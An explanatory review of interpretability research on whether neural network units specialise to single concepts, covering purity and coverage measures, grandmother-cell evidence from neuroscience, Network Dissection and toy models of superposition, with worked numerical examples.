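# Do neural network units specialise to single concepts, and how should partial specialisation be measured?

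## Units, concepts and what it means for one to match the other

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many small calculations arranged in layers. Training sets the numbers that govern these calculations, and in most networks nobody gives the inner parts a meaning in advance. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks compute, therefore have to work out afterwards what the parts do. One of the field's older approaches is to take a single part, look at the inputs that activate it most strongly, and name it after what they have in common, for example calling it a "dog neuron" or a "bus detector".

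Labelled pictures can be used to check whether a unit fits a name such as "dog neuron". The unit should respond when a picture contains a dog and stay quiet when it doesn't. Units with such names often fail one of these tests, and researchers disagree about how badly, partly because they count the failures differently.

### What a unit computes

The simplest part of a neural network is a neuron. It multiplies each of the previous layer's outputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through an activation function. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The activation function in the example is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the neuron's output, called its activation, is 0.666.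 Another neuron in the same layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum for the same inputs is about −3.02, so its activation is zero. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activation can change with the input.

Networks built for images often use convolution, in which a small filter slides over the whole picture and produces a map of activations, one for each position. Many researchers call the filter and its map a channel. Others call it a neuron, and some use "neuron" only for a single position in the map, a disagreement Feucht and Bau point out. Taking the highest or average value in the map gives one number for the picture.

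*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any function that gives a single number for each input. This includes neurons, channels, weighted mixtures of neurons (known as directions) and the latents of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active latents. An input may be a whole picture, a single pixel or a token, which is a word or part of one. The choice of input affects the score for how well a unit matches a concept, because a unit that responds to one wheel of every bus responds to every bus picture but to only a small share of the pixels that show a bus.

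### From an activation to "fires" or "does not fire"

Activations come in degrees, but most questions about specialisation are yes-or-no, so researchers set a threshold above which a unit counts as firing. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the usual rule, which counts a fixed top share of a unit's activations as firing, such as the highest 5%. Network Dissection, a method that matches channels in image networks to labelled concepts, used the top 1%. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several measures to the image classifier AlexNet. For one of them, they looked only at the 60 pictures that activated a unit most, out of 721,536, which is fewer than one in ten thousand.

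Under any of these rules, the researcher decides how often the unit counts as firing, and that choice can easily determine the result. A single threshold also treats all activations above it alike, but different concepts can occupy different parts of one neuron's range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) gives qualitative evidence of this from selected examples. For one neuron that responded mostly to science and technology news, texts near the middle of its activation range were about technology itself, while those near the top mixed technology with business. Where this happens, moving the threshold can change which concept the unit seems to match, as well as how well it matches.

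### What counts as a concept, and who labels it

Philosophers have not agreed on what a concept is, so Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, asks instead what concepts do. Freiesleben describes two functions. Concepts sort things into those they apply to and those they don't, and they allow people who have learned them to perform certain tasks, as a child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never seen. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. The set of human concepts changes over time and did not, for example, include "smartphone" a century ago.

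Recent work on neural networks defines concepts more broadly. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that someone can identify across different contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. "A dog" qualifies, and so might a regularity in texture that a network relies on but no one has named. Human-level concepts are the narrower set of categories that people use and can label, such as "dog", "bus" or "starts with S".

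The labels matter as much as the definition, because a measure of specialisation uses a yes-or-no label for each input as a stand-in for the concept. Some labels come with a dataset. ImageNet, the collection of photographs on which AlexNet was trained, has 1,000 categories, including separate ones for school bus, trolleybus and minibus but none for buses in general. Network Dissection used a collection of 60,000 images in which annotators had marked over a thousand visual concepts pixel by pixel. Other researchers ask paid raters whether a picture shows the concept and take the majority answer, or use a second model to label the pictures.

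Researchers can also generate pictures from a prompt and use the prompt as the label. Oikarinen and colleagues object that this leaves labels out, since a picture may well contain a dog that its prompt didn't mention. If a unit being tested for dogs fires on that picture, its response will be wrongly counted as an error because the dog label is missing.

### The two-by-two table

Each input belongs in one of four cells, depending on whether it has the concept label and whether the unit's activation is above the threshold.

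| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | *a* (hits) | *b* (false alarms) |
| Unit does not fire | *c* (misses) | *d* (correct silences) |

Let *n* be the number of inputs, so that *n* = *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*. Four shares follow.

- Purity is *a* / (*a* + *b*), the share of the inputs that fire the unit which contain the concept, or P(concept | unit fires).
- Coverage is *a* / (*a* + *c*), the share of the inputs containing the concept which fire the unit, or P(unit fires | concept).
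- Prevalence is (*a* + *c*) / *n*, the share of all inputs that contain the concept.
- Firing rate is (*a* + *b*) / *n*, the share of all inputs on which the unit fires.

False alarms lower purity, and misses lower coverage. A small example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows how purity and coverage can differ. The test set has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit fires only on the first three, so its firing rate is 0.5. Four people might propose four different names for it.

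| Proposed concept | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Purity | Coverage | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| cat | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.17 |
| pet | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| animal | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

"Dog" is too narrow a name for the unit. The unit fires on every dog, so coverage is perfect, and its firing on the cat lowers only purity. "Animal" is too broad. Every picture in the set shows an animal, so purity is uninformative because any unit would score 1. Of the three names, only "pet" scores 1 on both coverage and purity.

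The "animal" row also shows why prevalence should be reported with the other figures. A unit that fired at random would have, on average, a purity equal to the concept's prevalence and a coverage equal to its own firing rate. A purity of 0.3 is therefore no better than chance for a concept found in 30% of the inputs, but 300 times the chance level for one found in 0.1% of them.

The four shares constrain one another, since purity × firing rate and coverage × prevalence both equal *a* / *n*. If a researcher counts the top 1% of activations as firing, coverage of a concept present in 10% of the inputs cannot exceed 10%, however good the unit is. For a concept present in 0.1% of the inputs, purity cannot exceed 10%. Purity and coverage can both reach 100% only if the unit fires exactly as often as the concept occurs.

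A unit is perfectly specialised for a concept if its purity and coverage both equal 1 at some threshold. For example, a unit's activations for the same six pictures might be 0.9 for the first dog, 0.7 for the cat, 0.6 for the second dog, 0.3 for the bear, 0.1 for the monkey and 0 for the flamingo. At a threshold of 0.5, the unit fires on all three pets and nothing else, so its purity and coverage for "pet" are both 1. At 0.8 it fires only on the first dog, so purity is still 1 but coverage drops to one third. At 0.2 it fires on the three pets and the bear, so coverage is 1 but purity drops to three quarters. The unit is perfectly specialised for "pet" because the threshold of 0.5 works. It is not perfectly specialised for "dog" because the cat's activation is between those of the two dogs, so any threshold low enough to include both dogs also includes the cat.

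*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) states the same two requirements more formally, as detecting a concept and separating it. A single unit detects a concept if it activates on every input that contains the concept (full coverage), and separates it if it also activates on no other input. Detection alone is a weak condition, because one unit can detect many concepts and many units can detect the same one. A unit that activated on every input would detect every concept.

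### Precision and recall

Statisticians already have names for purity and coverage. The papers use these names often, but in opposite senses.

Gale and colleagues treat the unit as a classifier, with its firing as the guess and the label as the truth. Precision, the share of guesses that are right, therefore measures purity, and recall measures coverage. Oikarinen and colleagues test how well an explanation, such as the word "dog", predicts the unit's firing. The label is now the guess and the firing is the truth. This swaps false alarms and misses, so recall measures purity and precision measures coverage.

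| | Purity | Coverage | "Dog" as a name for the six-picture unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gale and colleagues | precision | recall | precision 0.67, recall 1 |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | recall | precision | recall 0.67, precision 1 |

Both usages are valid. Oikarinen and colleagues call the choice arbitrary and note that other papers make the opposite one. But precision in one tradition is recall in the other, so a reader who carries a warning that "recall is misleading" from one to the other will distrust the wrong number. "Purity" and "coverage" mean the same thing whether the unit predicts the concept or the concept predicts the unit.

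### The terms of the dispute

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one concept, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a polysemantic neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A unit is localist, or a grandmother cell, if all its activations for one class are higher than all its activations for every other class. This is the same as perfect specialisation. In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many concepts. For example, "dog" might be units 1 and 2 firing together, "cat" units 1 and 3, and "bus" units 2 and 3.

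Whether a unit counts as monosemantic or polysemantic depends on which concepts are considered. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) points out that a unit responding to cats and dogs is monosemantic if the concepts are about as broad as "mammal", and polysemantic if they are individual species. Similarly, the classification of the pet unit above depends on whether the list of labels includes "pet", even though the unit's behaviour is fixed.

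*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) notes that whether individual neurons correspond to single concepts is an open question in both neuroscience and AI. For artificial networks, there are broadly three answers. One is that single units do come to stand for single concepts. Freiesleben counts Olah and colleagues as perhaps the strongest proponents of this view, although they allow that a direction is sometimes a better unit than a neuron. Another is that concepts are spread across many units, so a name for any one unit is at best a rough summary. The third is that neurons are often polysemantic, but specialised units exist and have to be extracted. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) describes this extraction as the aim of sparse autoencoders.

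Some of the disagreement is about which errors to count. A unit with high purity and low coverage looks like good evidence for single-concept units if only false alarms count, but like a failed detector if misses count too. Some of it is about whether human labels are the right standard, because a unit that scores badly against every label may still track something definite for which people have no word. Some of it is also about what a match would prove. Freiesleben holds that a unit represents a concept only if the unit activates when the concept is present, and if removing or altering the unit also removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. The two-by-two table is evidence only about the first condition, since it records when a unit fires but not how the rest of the network uses the unit's output.

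## The case that single units come to stand for single concepts

The idea that a single cell might stand for a single thing started in neuroscience, partly as a joke. Around 1969 Jerry Lettvin, a cognitive scientist at MIT, told his students about an imaginary neurosurgeon who cured a patient's obsession with his mother by cutting out several thousand "mother cells", which responded only to her. The surgeon then moved on to studying "grandmother cells". Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed something similar in 1967, which he called gnostic neurons. In 1969 Gross and colleagues found a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex that responded selectively to pictures of hands. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, recount that Gross was nervous about calling it a "hand cell", and that dozens of studies have since reported similar findings.

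Present-day defenders of grandmother cells accept that a brain may have more than one cell for each concept. Bowers and colleagues hold that any biologically plausible version of the idea needs many cells for the same thing, so that losing one makes little difference. They also separate selectivity from sparseness. A unit is selective if it responds to few kinds of input, and a code is sparse if few units respond to any one input. If a hundred units respond only to dogs, each is highly selective, even though a picture of a dog activates all hundred. Counting how many cells fire for a picture therefore doesn't show whether any of them is a grandmother cell.

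### Concept cells in human patients

The best-known evidence comes from Quian Quiroga and colleagues (2005), who recorded single neurons in people with epilepsy while showing them photographs. One neuron responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to the other people, objects and scenes they tested. Another responded to pictures of Halle Berry and also to her written name. The response to the name is more striking, because no shared shape or colour can explain why the neuron responded to both the name and the pictures.

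The researchers did not conclude that they had found grandmother cells, because their sample of stimuli was too small to show that a neuron responds to only one person or object. Suppose that a patient can recognise 10,000 people and objects, and that a neuron responds to 100 of them. If the researchers show the patient 100 of the 10,000 at random, there is a 37% chance that exactly one will activate the neuron, which would then appear to respond to that one alone.

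The sample of neurons was also small. Electrodes record from only a tiny fraction of the cells in a brain, so if just one neuron stood for Aniston, the chance of finding it would have been extremely low. It is far more likely that many neurons respond to her, or that each neuron responds to many people. If many neurons respond only to Aniston, that would be consistent with the redundant grandmother cells that Bowers and colleagues describe. If each neuron responds to many people, the neurons would form a distributed code in which few fire at a time.

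Waydo and colleagues (2006) estimated that the most selective of these neurons would respond to between 50 and 150 people or objects if there were time to find the right pictures. Bowers (2017), in *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models*, replies that units in localist models also respond to many items. He cites recordings from a model of word reading that has one unit for each of about 30,000 words. The DOG unit responds most strongly to DOG but also somewhat to LOG, FOG and JOG, and units in the model respond to about 50 words each. Plaut and McClelland (2010), replying to an earlier paper by Bowers, had already observed that localist units often respond to similar items too, which makes it hard to tell localist and distributed codes apart by activity alone.

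This reply defends the grandmother cell theory against Waydo's estimate, but it also weakens the original evidence. If a unit that stands for DOG can respond to 50 words, a few dozen photographs can neither confirm nor refute the theory. A proper test would cover every unit and every possible input, which is impossible in a brain but easy in a small artificial network.

### Holding several things at once

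*Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), by Bowers, Vankov, Damian and Davis, offers a reason to expect localist units in some networks. The distributed code described earlier, in which "dog", "cat" and "bus" are each a different pair out of three units, works well for one concept at a time. But if a network has to remember any two of these concepts at once, it will activate all three units, so the two concepts can't be recovered from the pattern.

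Researchers call this problem the superposition catastrophe. "Superposition" here means overlaying several patterns at once, though interpretability researchers now mostly use the word for storing more features than a layer has dimensions. Giving each concept its own unit removes the problem. University of Bristol's *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (2014), a press release on the paper, gives the example of one unit for RACHEL, another for MONICA and a third for JOEY, which can all be active together without ambiguity.

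Bowers and his co-authors tested the idea with recurrent networks, in which the hidden units feed back into one another and can carry information from one step to the next. When their network had to hold several words at once, it learned localist units for letters and for whole words, and the number of these units grew with the degree of overlap. Unit 89 of 200, for instance, responded selectively to the word "cot". When the network had to store only one word at a time, each unit responded to many words.

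The 2015 follow-up gives fuller numbers. Bowers and colleagues made up 1,000 three-part words, each with one of ten beginnings, one of ten vowels and one of ten endings. They trained networks with 200 hidden units to repeat words from a vocabulary of either 30 or 300, presented either singly or in lists of up to nine. Then they showed each trained network all 1,000 words, one at a time, and recorded every hidden unit. For each unit and letter, their selectivity score is the smallest gap in activation between a word that contains the letter and a word that doesn't:

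selectivity = (lowest activation for any word with the letter) − (highest activation for any word without it)

Activations lie between 0 and 1, so the score lies between −1 and 1. Any score above zero means the unit is perfectly specialised for the letter. Unit 18 in one network scored 0.73 for the letter K. It was active for every word containing a K and almost inactive for all other words.

| Training | Vocabulary | Recall of new words | Units scoring above 0.5 |
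|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 30 | 81% | 0 |
| One word at a time | 300 | 100% | 0 |
| Lists of words | 30 | almost none | 0 |
| Lists of words | 300 | nearly as good as for trained words | 14 |

At a more lenient cut-off of 0.1, the network trained on lists from the large vocabulary had 33 selective units, although four of them were inactive for their letter rather than active. Bowers and colleagues ran all the simulations five more times, and localist units again appeared only under these conditions, with an average of 12.4 units above the 0.5 cut-off.

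Their explanation is that a network with a small vocabulary can use a distributed code, because it can resolve an ambiguous blend by selecting the most likely combination of words from its vocabulary. However, this makes it very poor at recalling new words. With 300 words, too many combinations fit the same blend for this method to work, so the network has to dedicate units to individual letters. It can then recall new words too, because they are made of the same letters.

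Bowers and colleagues tested whether recalling lists produces selective units only because it is harder and takes more training. They made the single-word task harder by cutting the hidden units from 200 to as few as 10. The smallest network needed ten million training trials, but no unit in any of these smaller networks scored above 0.5. They also retrained a model by Botvinick and Plaut that could recall new syllables in lists, and found that 18 of its 75 hidden units scored above 0.5.

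This is the best evidence for localist units in the strict sense, since the researchers tested every unit on every possible word. But only 14 of the 200 units (7%) were localist. A typical word activated about 14% of the hidden units above 0.5, so the localist units worked alongside many others that responded to all sorts of words. Switching off single letter units also had mixed effects on recall.

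It is less certain that the superposition catastrophe produces such units. *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021), a doctoral thesis from Bowers's university, reports a failure to replicate the 2014 result. In Martin's recurrent networks, more pressure to keep overlapping items apart did not lead to more highly selective units. Bowers also describes localist units that appeared without any such pressure. He and Vankov trained a network on photographs of faces, one at a time, with several photographs for each person, and 16 of its 500 hidden units fired selectively for one person's face. Both results are compatible with the existence of localist units, but they suggest that the need to hold several things at once is not the whole explanation for them, and perhaps not the main one.

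### Object detectors in image networks

Image classifiers label one photograph at a time. Garagnani (2024), in *On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks*, argues that standard feed-forward networks, in which signals pass only from input to output, cannot hold several concepts active at once. Bowers's argument would therefore give no particular reason to expect localist units in such networks. Researchers nevertheless began to report highly selective units in them at about the same time.

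Zhou and colleagues (2015) studied two convolutional networks, one trained to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object and the other into 205 kinds of scene. According to Gale and colleagues' description of the method, they collected the 60 pictures that activated each unit most and picked out the part of each picture that was responsible. Independent raters then identified what these parts showed. If 50 of the 60 showed a lamp, the unit's score for "lamp" was 50/60, or 0.83. Any unit that scored above 0.75 counted as an object detector, and Zhou and colleagues found many in both networks.

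The scene network is stronger evidence for the view. Its training labels were kinds of place, such as "kitchen" or "bedroom", and did not name the objects in the pictures. If it still developed units for objects, it learned those categories because they were useful for recognising places. However, a unit's score measures purity only among the 60 pictures that activate it most, so it leaves out lamps in all the other pictures. Gale and colleagues later measured units of this kind on many more pictures and found that the units either missed most examples of their object or fired on many other things.

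Two years later Bau and colleagues (2017) replaced the raters with an automatic procedure, Network Dissection. The researcher runs a picture whose pixels are labelled by concept through the network and marks the areas where one channel's activation is above a high threshold. The channel's score for a concept is the intersection over union (IoU) of the marked area and the area labelled with that concept, which is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one. If a channel fires on 300 pixels, a dog covers 200 and the two areas share 100, the IoU is 100/400, or 0.25. The researcher repeats the comparison for every labelled concept to find the one that fits the channel best.

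Network Dissection counts a channel as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. This threshold is low enough that a channel can pass while missing most of the concept. Still, the procedure improved on the earlier one because it penalises misses as well as false alarms, and it can test every channel in a layer against more than a thousand concepts without asking people to judge the channels.

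Bau and colleagues also tested whether the matches belonged to single channels. A layer with 256 channels produces 256 numbers at each position in the picture. A random rotation of the layer replaces each channel with a weighted mixture of all 256. This loses no information, because the reverse rotation restores the original numbers exactly. If concepts were spread across the channels without being tied to individual ones, the mixtures should match about as many concepts as the original channels do. Bau and colleagues found that the mixtures matched fewer concepts.

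This result is stronger evidence than a list of impressive-looking units. The low threshold of 0.04 was the same before and after the rotation, so leniency alone cannot explain the drop. Something about training aligns concepts with single units, at least to some extent. The activation function may contribute, since it acts on each unit separately and so treats single units differently from mixtures. The test cannot show that single units are the best place to look, because it compared them only with random mixtures, and a carefully chosen mixture might match a concept better than any single unit does.

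Olah, Cammarata and colleagues went further in 2020. As Freiesleben summarises their position, they examined many neurons by generating pictures that activate them strongly, and concluded that units store separate concepts. They also interpreted the arithmetic between layers as a kind of reasoning with these concepts. On this interpretation, a car unit with large positive weights from a wheel unit and a window unit combines wheels and windows into a car. Finally, they suggested that the concepts are universal, meaning that any network that learns a given task has to develop the same ones.

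If this were right, a researcher could read a network almost like a diagram by naming the units and then following the weights between them. The philosopher Räz (2023) finds the evidence for concepts in individual units compelling, although he wants researchers to use more varied methods. Freiesleben considers the evidence very weak and much of it anecdotal, partly because researchers rarely say in advance what would count against the claim. That criticism fits units that researchers chose to display after looking at thousands. It fits the rotation test less well, because the mixtures could have matched just as many concepts, which would have counted against the claim.

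### Neurons that specialise on clustered data

In all the work on photographs, nobody knows which concepts a network ought to have learned. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Revenge of Monosemanticity* by generating their own data. Each input is a list of 60 numbers and belongs to one of 25 equally common clusters. The first 25 numbers identify the cluster. For an input from cluster 3, the third number is near 1 and the other 24 are near 0. Within each cluster, the correct output depends on only one of the next 25 numbers. For cluster 3 it is the 28th number, and the network has to learn a curve that turns this number into the correct output. The last ten numbers are noise.

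The network has one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons and learns from 500,000 examples without cluster labels. To do well, it has to infer which cluster an input belongs to and then apply that cluster's curve to the right number.

Abedsoltan and colleagues measure two things. The specialisation score shows whether a neuron's incoming weights are concentrated on a single cluster. Let *w* be the neuron's weights, μ the direction that identifies cluster *c*, and *v* the direction that determines the answer in that cluster, with both directions of length 1. Then

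*S* = √[(*w*·μ)² + (*w*·*v*)²] / ‖*w*‖

and the neuron's score is its highest *S* for any cluster. A score of 1 means that all of its weight lies on the two relevant inputs out of 60. The researchers call a neuron specialised if it scores at least 0.9, which means that those two inputs account for at least 81% of its squared weight.

The monosemanticity score shows what the neuron responds to. The "energy" of a neuron in a cluster is its average squared activation for inputs from that cluster, and the score is the share of the total that comes from the neuron's own cluster *c*:

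*M* = (energy in cluster *c*) / (sum of the energies in all 25 clusters)

A neuron that responded equally to every cluster would score 1/25, or 0.04. Abedsoltan and colleagues ran the experiment with four activation functions. GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU. ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated, so each neuron computes two weighted sums, transforms one and multiplies it by the other. The table covers only "active" neurons, the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of the layer's importance, measured by the size of the weights.

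| Activation function | Active neurons (of 4,096) | Specialised (% of active) | Mean *M* of specialised neurons | *M* above 0.5 (% of specialised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7 | 0.65 | 65.7 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7 | 0.44 | 45.7 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3 | 0.945 | 95.6 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7 | 0.67 | 71.8 |
| Chance | – | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

All four networks score far above chance. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of active neurons that are specialised and also have most of their energy in one cluster: about 10% for ReLU, 36% for GELU, 41% for SwiGLU and 42% for ReGLU. The two scores can differ within a network. In the GELU network, more than three quarters of active neurons have weights aimed at one cluster, but fewer than half of those get most of their energy from it. In a harder version with 50 clusters, whose directions were no longer at right angles, 22% of the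 active ReLU neurons were specialised and their mean *M* rose to 0.97.

Some theory also supports the result. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that in a simplified ReLU network with very small starting weights, every neuron turns towards a single cluster early in training, because directions that mix several clusters are unstable. The proof doesn't require the clusters to be well separated, but it covers only the weights, not which inputs activate the neurons. A further theorem shows that specialisation helps as the number of clusters grows, because a network that can devote neurons to single clusters then needs far fewer examples than the kernel methods in the comparison, which have to use one set of features for all the clusters.

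A neuron can score highly on *M* more easily than on purity and coverage. If its energy is 10 in its own cluster and 0.4 in each of the other 24, its *M* is 10/19.6, or 0.51. That counts as mostly monosemantic, but the neuron may well be firing weakly on inputs from every cluster. A neuron can also have a high *M* while missing most of its cluster. One that fired on a tenth of the inputs in its cluster and on nothing else would have an *M* of 1 and a coverage of 0.1. This could easily happen here, because a specialised neuron's weights may point partly along the number that determines the answer, and that number varies widely within a cluster. Such a neuron would detect something narrower than the cluster, such as "cluster 3 with a high value in 28th place".

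It is also unclear how much of this carries over to natural concepts. The number that marks a cluster is near 1 inside it and near 0 outside it, a gap of eight standard deviations, so almost no input is ambiguous. Dogs and wolves are harder to separate. Each input also belongs to exactly one cluster, whereas a photograph can show a dog, a bus and a street together, and every dog is also an animal.

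Martin's thesis suggests that the clean separation matters a good deal. In one experiment, Martin trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and gave some of the digits an extra mark, four pixels in a place unique to that digit. The marks raised selectivity for those digits, but only 12 of some 30,000 units separated one digit perfectly from all the others, and in all 12 cases it was a marked digit. Selectivity fell when Martin shuffled the examples of different digits together, so that the members of a class no longer resembled one another.

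Finally, the networks of Abedsoltan and colleagues have 4,096 neurons for 25 clusters, or more than 160 per cluster. A network trained on photographs or text has to handle far more concepts and may not have a neuron for each one.

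## The case that concepts are spread across many units

Assigning one unit to each concept is the easiest scheme to understand and to build by hand, but networks can also work without it. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call this scheme a local representation and make the classic case for distributed codes instead. If their arguments also apply to networks that learn from data, units that respond to only one concept should be rare.

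### Efficiency, generalisation and damage

Distributed codes are efficient because a group of units can form more patterns of activity than it has units. Ten units with one concept each can represent ten concepts. If each pair of active units represents a concept, the same ten units can represent 45, and if every on-off pattern does, they can represent 1,024.

The saving is largest when the network represents one concept at a time, because overlapping patterns are hard to separate when they are active together. Hinton and colleagues noticed this problem before Bowers used it to argue for localist units. If "chimpanzee" and "onion" are patterns over the same units, a network can't easily represent both at once, which makes it hard to store the fact that chimpanzees like onions. Hinton and colleagues solve this by giving each role its own group of units, one for the animal that does the liking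 and one for the thing it likes. Either group can hold any concept as a pattern, so each group stands for a role and no single unit stands for a concept. A short sentence needs only a few groups, but a list of nine words would need nine.

Shared units also let a network generalise. When the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, training changes the weights leading out of the units in the chimpanzee pattern. If the gorilla pattern uses many of the same units, the network will predict that gorillas like onions too. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans don't, the weights from the units common to all apes change back, while the weights from the units that distinguish chimpanzees still encode the fact about onions. With one unit per species, learning a fact about chimpanzees would leave the gorilla unit's weights unchanged, so the network would need another mechanism to generalise.

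The same overlap causes interference when two concepts are unrelated, because learning about one distorts what the network has stored about the other. Hinton and colleagues note that patterns that don't overlap would remove both the interference and the generalisation.

The benefit therefore comes from sharing units between related concepts, and specialised units can be shared in this way. A unit that is active for every ape and nothing else is specialised for "ape", even though it is a poor detector of chimpanzees. Generalisation does not explain why the InceptionV1 neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

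The third traditional argument is that spreading a concept across many units protects it from damage. If a concept has only one unit, losing that unit loses the concept. If the concept is a pattern over a hundred units, losing one changes the pattern only slightly, and a network that can complete a pattern from a partial or faulty cue may well fill the gap. But the redundant grandmother cells that Bowers and colleagues describe would give similar protection, though they would require more units. The argument therefore counts against relying on a single unit for each concept, but not against specialised units in general.

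### The counting argument

A network can have duplicate units for a concept only if it has units to spare, and it may not. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* argues that a network with more independent concepts than neurons cannot give each concept a direction at right angles to all the others, so it cannot give each concept its own neuron either.

This argument is correct, but it shows only that some concepts must share units or go unrepresented, not that any particular unit is shared. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and the network could use 10,000 concepts. Of those units, 900 could each represent one concept while the other 100 share the remaining 9,100. Most of the 10,000 concepts could also go unrepresented. No one knows how many independent concepts a network trained on text or photographs uses.

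*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) tested small networks trained to recover known features. When neurons started with a negative bias, which keeps a neuron inactive unless its input is strong enough, a large fraction became monosemantic, even in networks with fewer neurons than features. This did not happen without the negative bias. On this task, networks could be made more monosemantic without performing worse. However, monosemantic networks did better than polysemantic ones only when neurons outnumbered features, and did worse when features far outnumbered neurons.

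Adding neurons would ease the shortage, but the 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* suggests that building large monosemantic models may be impractical without orders of magnitude more computing power.

### Three features in two dimensions

A network with too few units to give each concept its own can leave out the extra concepts or overlap them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) investigated when training leads to overlap in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They use "feature" loosely for a property of the input that a network can represent, whether or not people have a word for it, and they treat each feature as a direction in activation space. A layer of two neurons has two dimensions, so it has room for only two directions at right angles. If it represents a third feature, the features are in superposition.

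Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, give an example with three directions 120° apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To store the features, the layer multiplies each feature's direction by its value and adds the results. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each of the two activations by the corresponding number in that feature's direction, adds the products and applies a ReLU.

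| Values of A, B, C | Activations of the two neurons | Readout before the ReLU | Readout after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The unwanted numbers in the third column are interference. When only one feature is present, all the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the readout is exact. When two are present, each weakens the other by half. When all three are present, they cancel out, so no readout could distinguish this input from one with no features.

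Overlap therefore causes errors only when features occur together, which is why it suits rare features. Suppose each feature is present (1) with probability *p* and otherwise absent (0), independently of the others. A layer that gives A and B a neuron each and always reads C as absent has a squared error of 1 whenever C is present, so its average error is *p*. The 120° arrangement has a total squared error of 0.5 when exactly two features are present and 3 when all three are, so its average error is 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³.

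| *p* | Average error, ignoring C | Average error, overlapping all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00015 |

Overlap is slightly worse for features present half the time, but about 66 times better for features present in 1% of inputs.

Elhage and colleagues found that networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. They trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always active, the networks represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, with the directions forming a pentagon. Larger layers have room for many more features, because the number of directions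 that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### From directions to neurons

Superposition is about the directions that represent features, so it doesn't by itself determine how single neurons behave. In the 120° arrangement, the first neuron is positive for A alone and negative for B or C alone. If all three directions turn by 60°, the readout works equally well, but the first neuron is now as active for A as for C. If both features are rare and equally common, its purity for either is about one half. Polysemantic neurons can also appear without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features are at right angles but at 45° to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features.

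In most hidden layers, however, the activation function favours aligning features with neurons during training. Elhage and colleagues studied this with ten features and five neurons, each followed by a ReLU. Each feature was three quarters as important as the one before. For each level of feature rarity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest error.

| Chance that a feature is active | Neurons with one feature each | Other neurons |
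|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | none |
| 20–50% | 3 | 2 neurons share 3 features |
| 15% | 2 | 3 neurons share 5 features |
| 12% | 1 | 4 neurons share 6 features |
| 5–8% | 0 | 5 neurons share 8 features |
| 4% or less | 0 | each feature is a pair of neurons |

Every row has ten features and five neurons, so the counting argument applies equally to all of them. The rows differ in how rare the features are, and the number of specialised neurons varies with this, from all five to none. In the last row, the network learns the pair code described earlier for "dog", "cat" and "bus". Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, enough for each feature to have its own.

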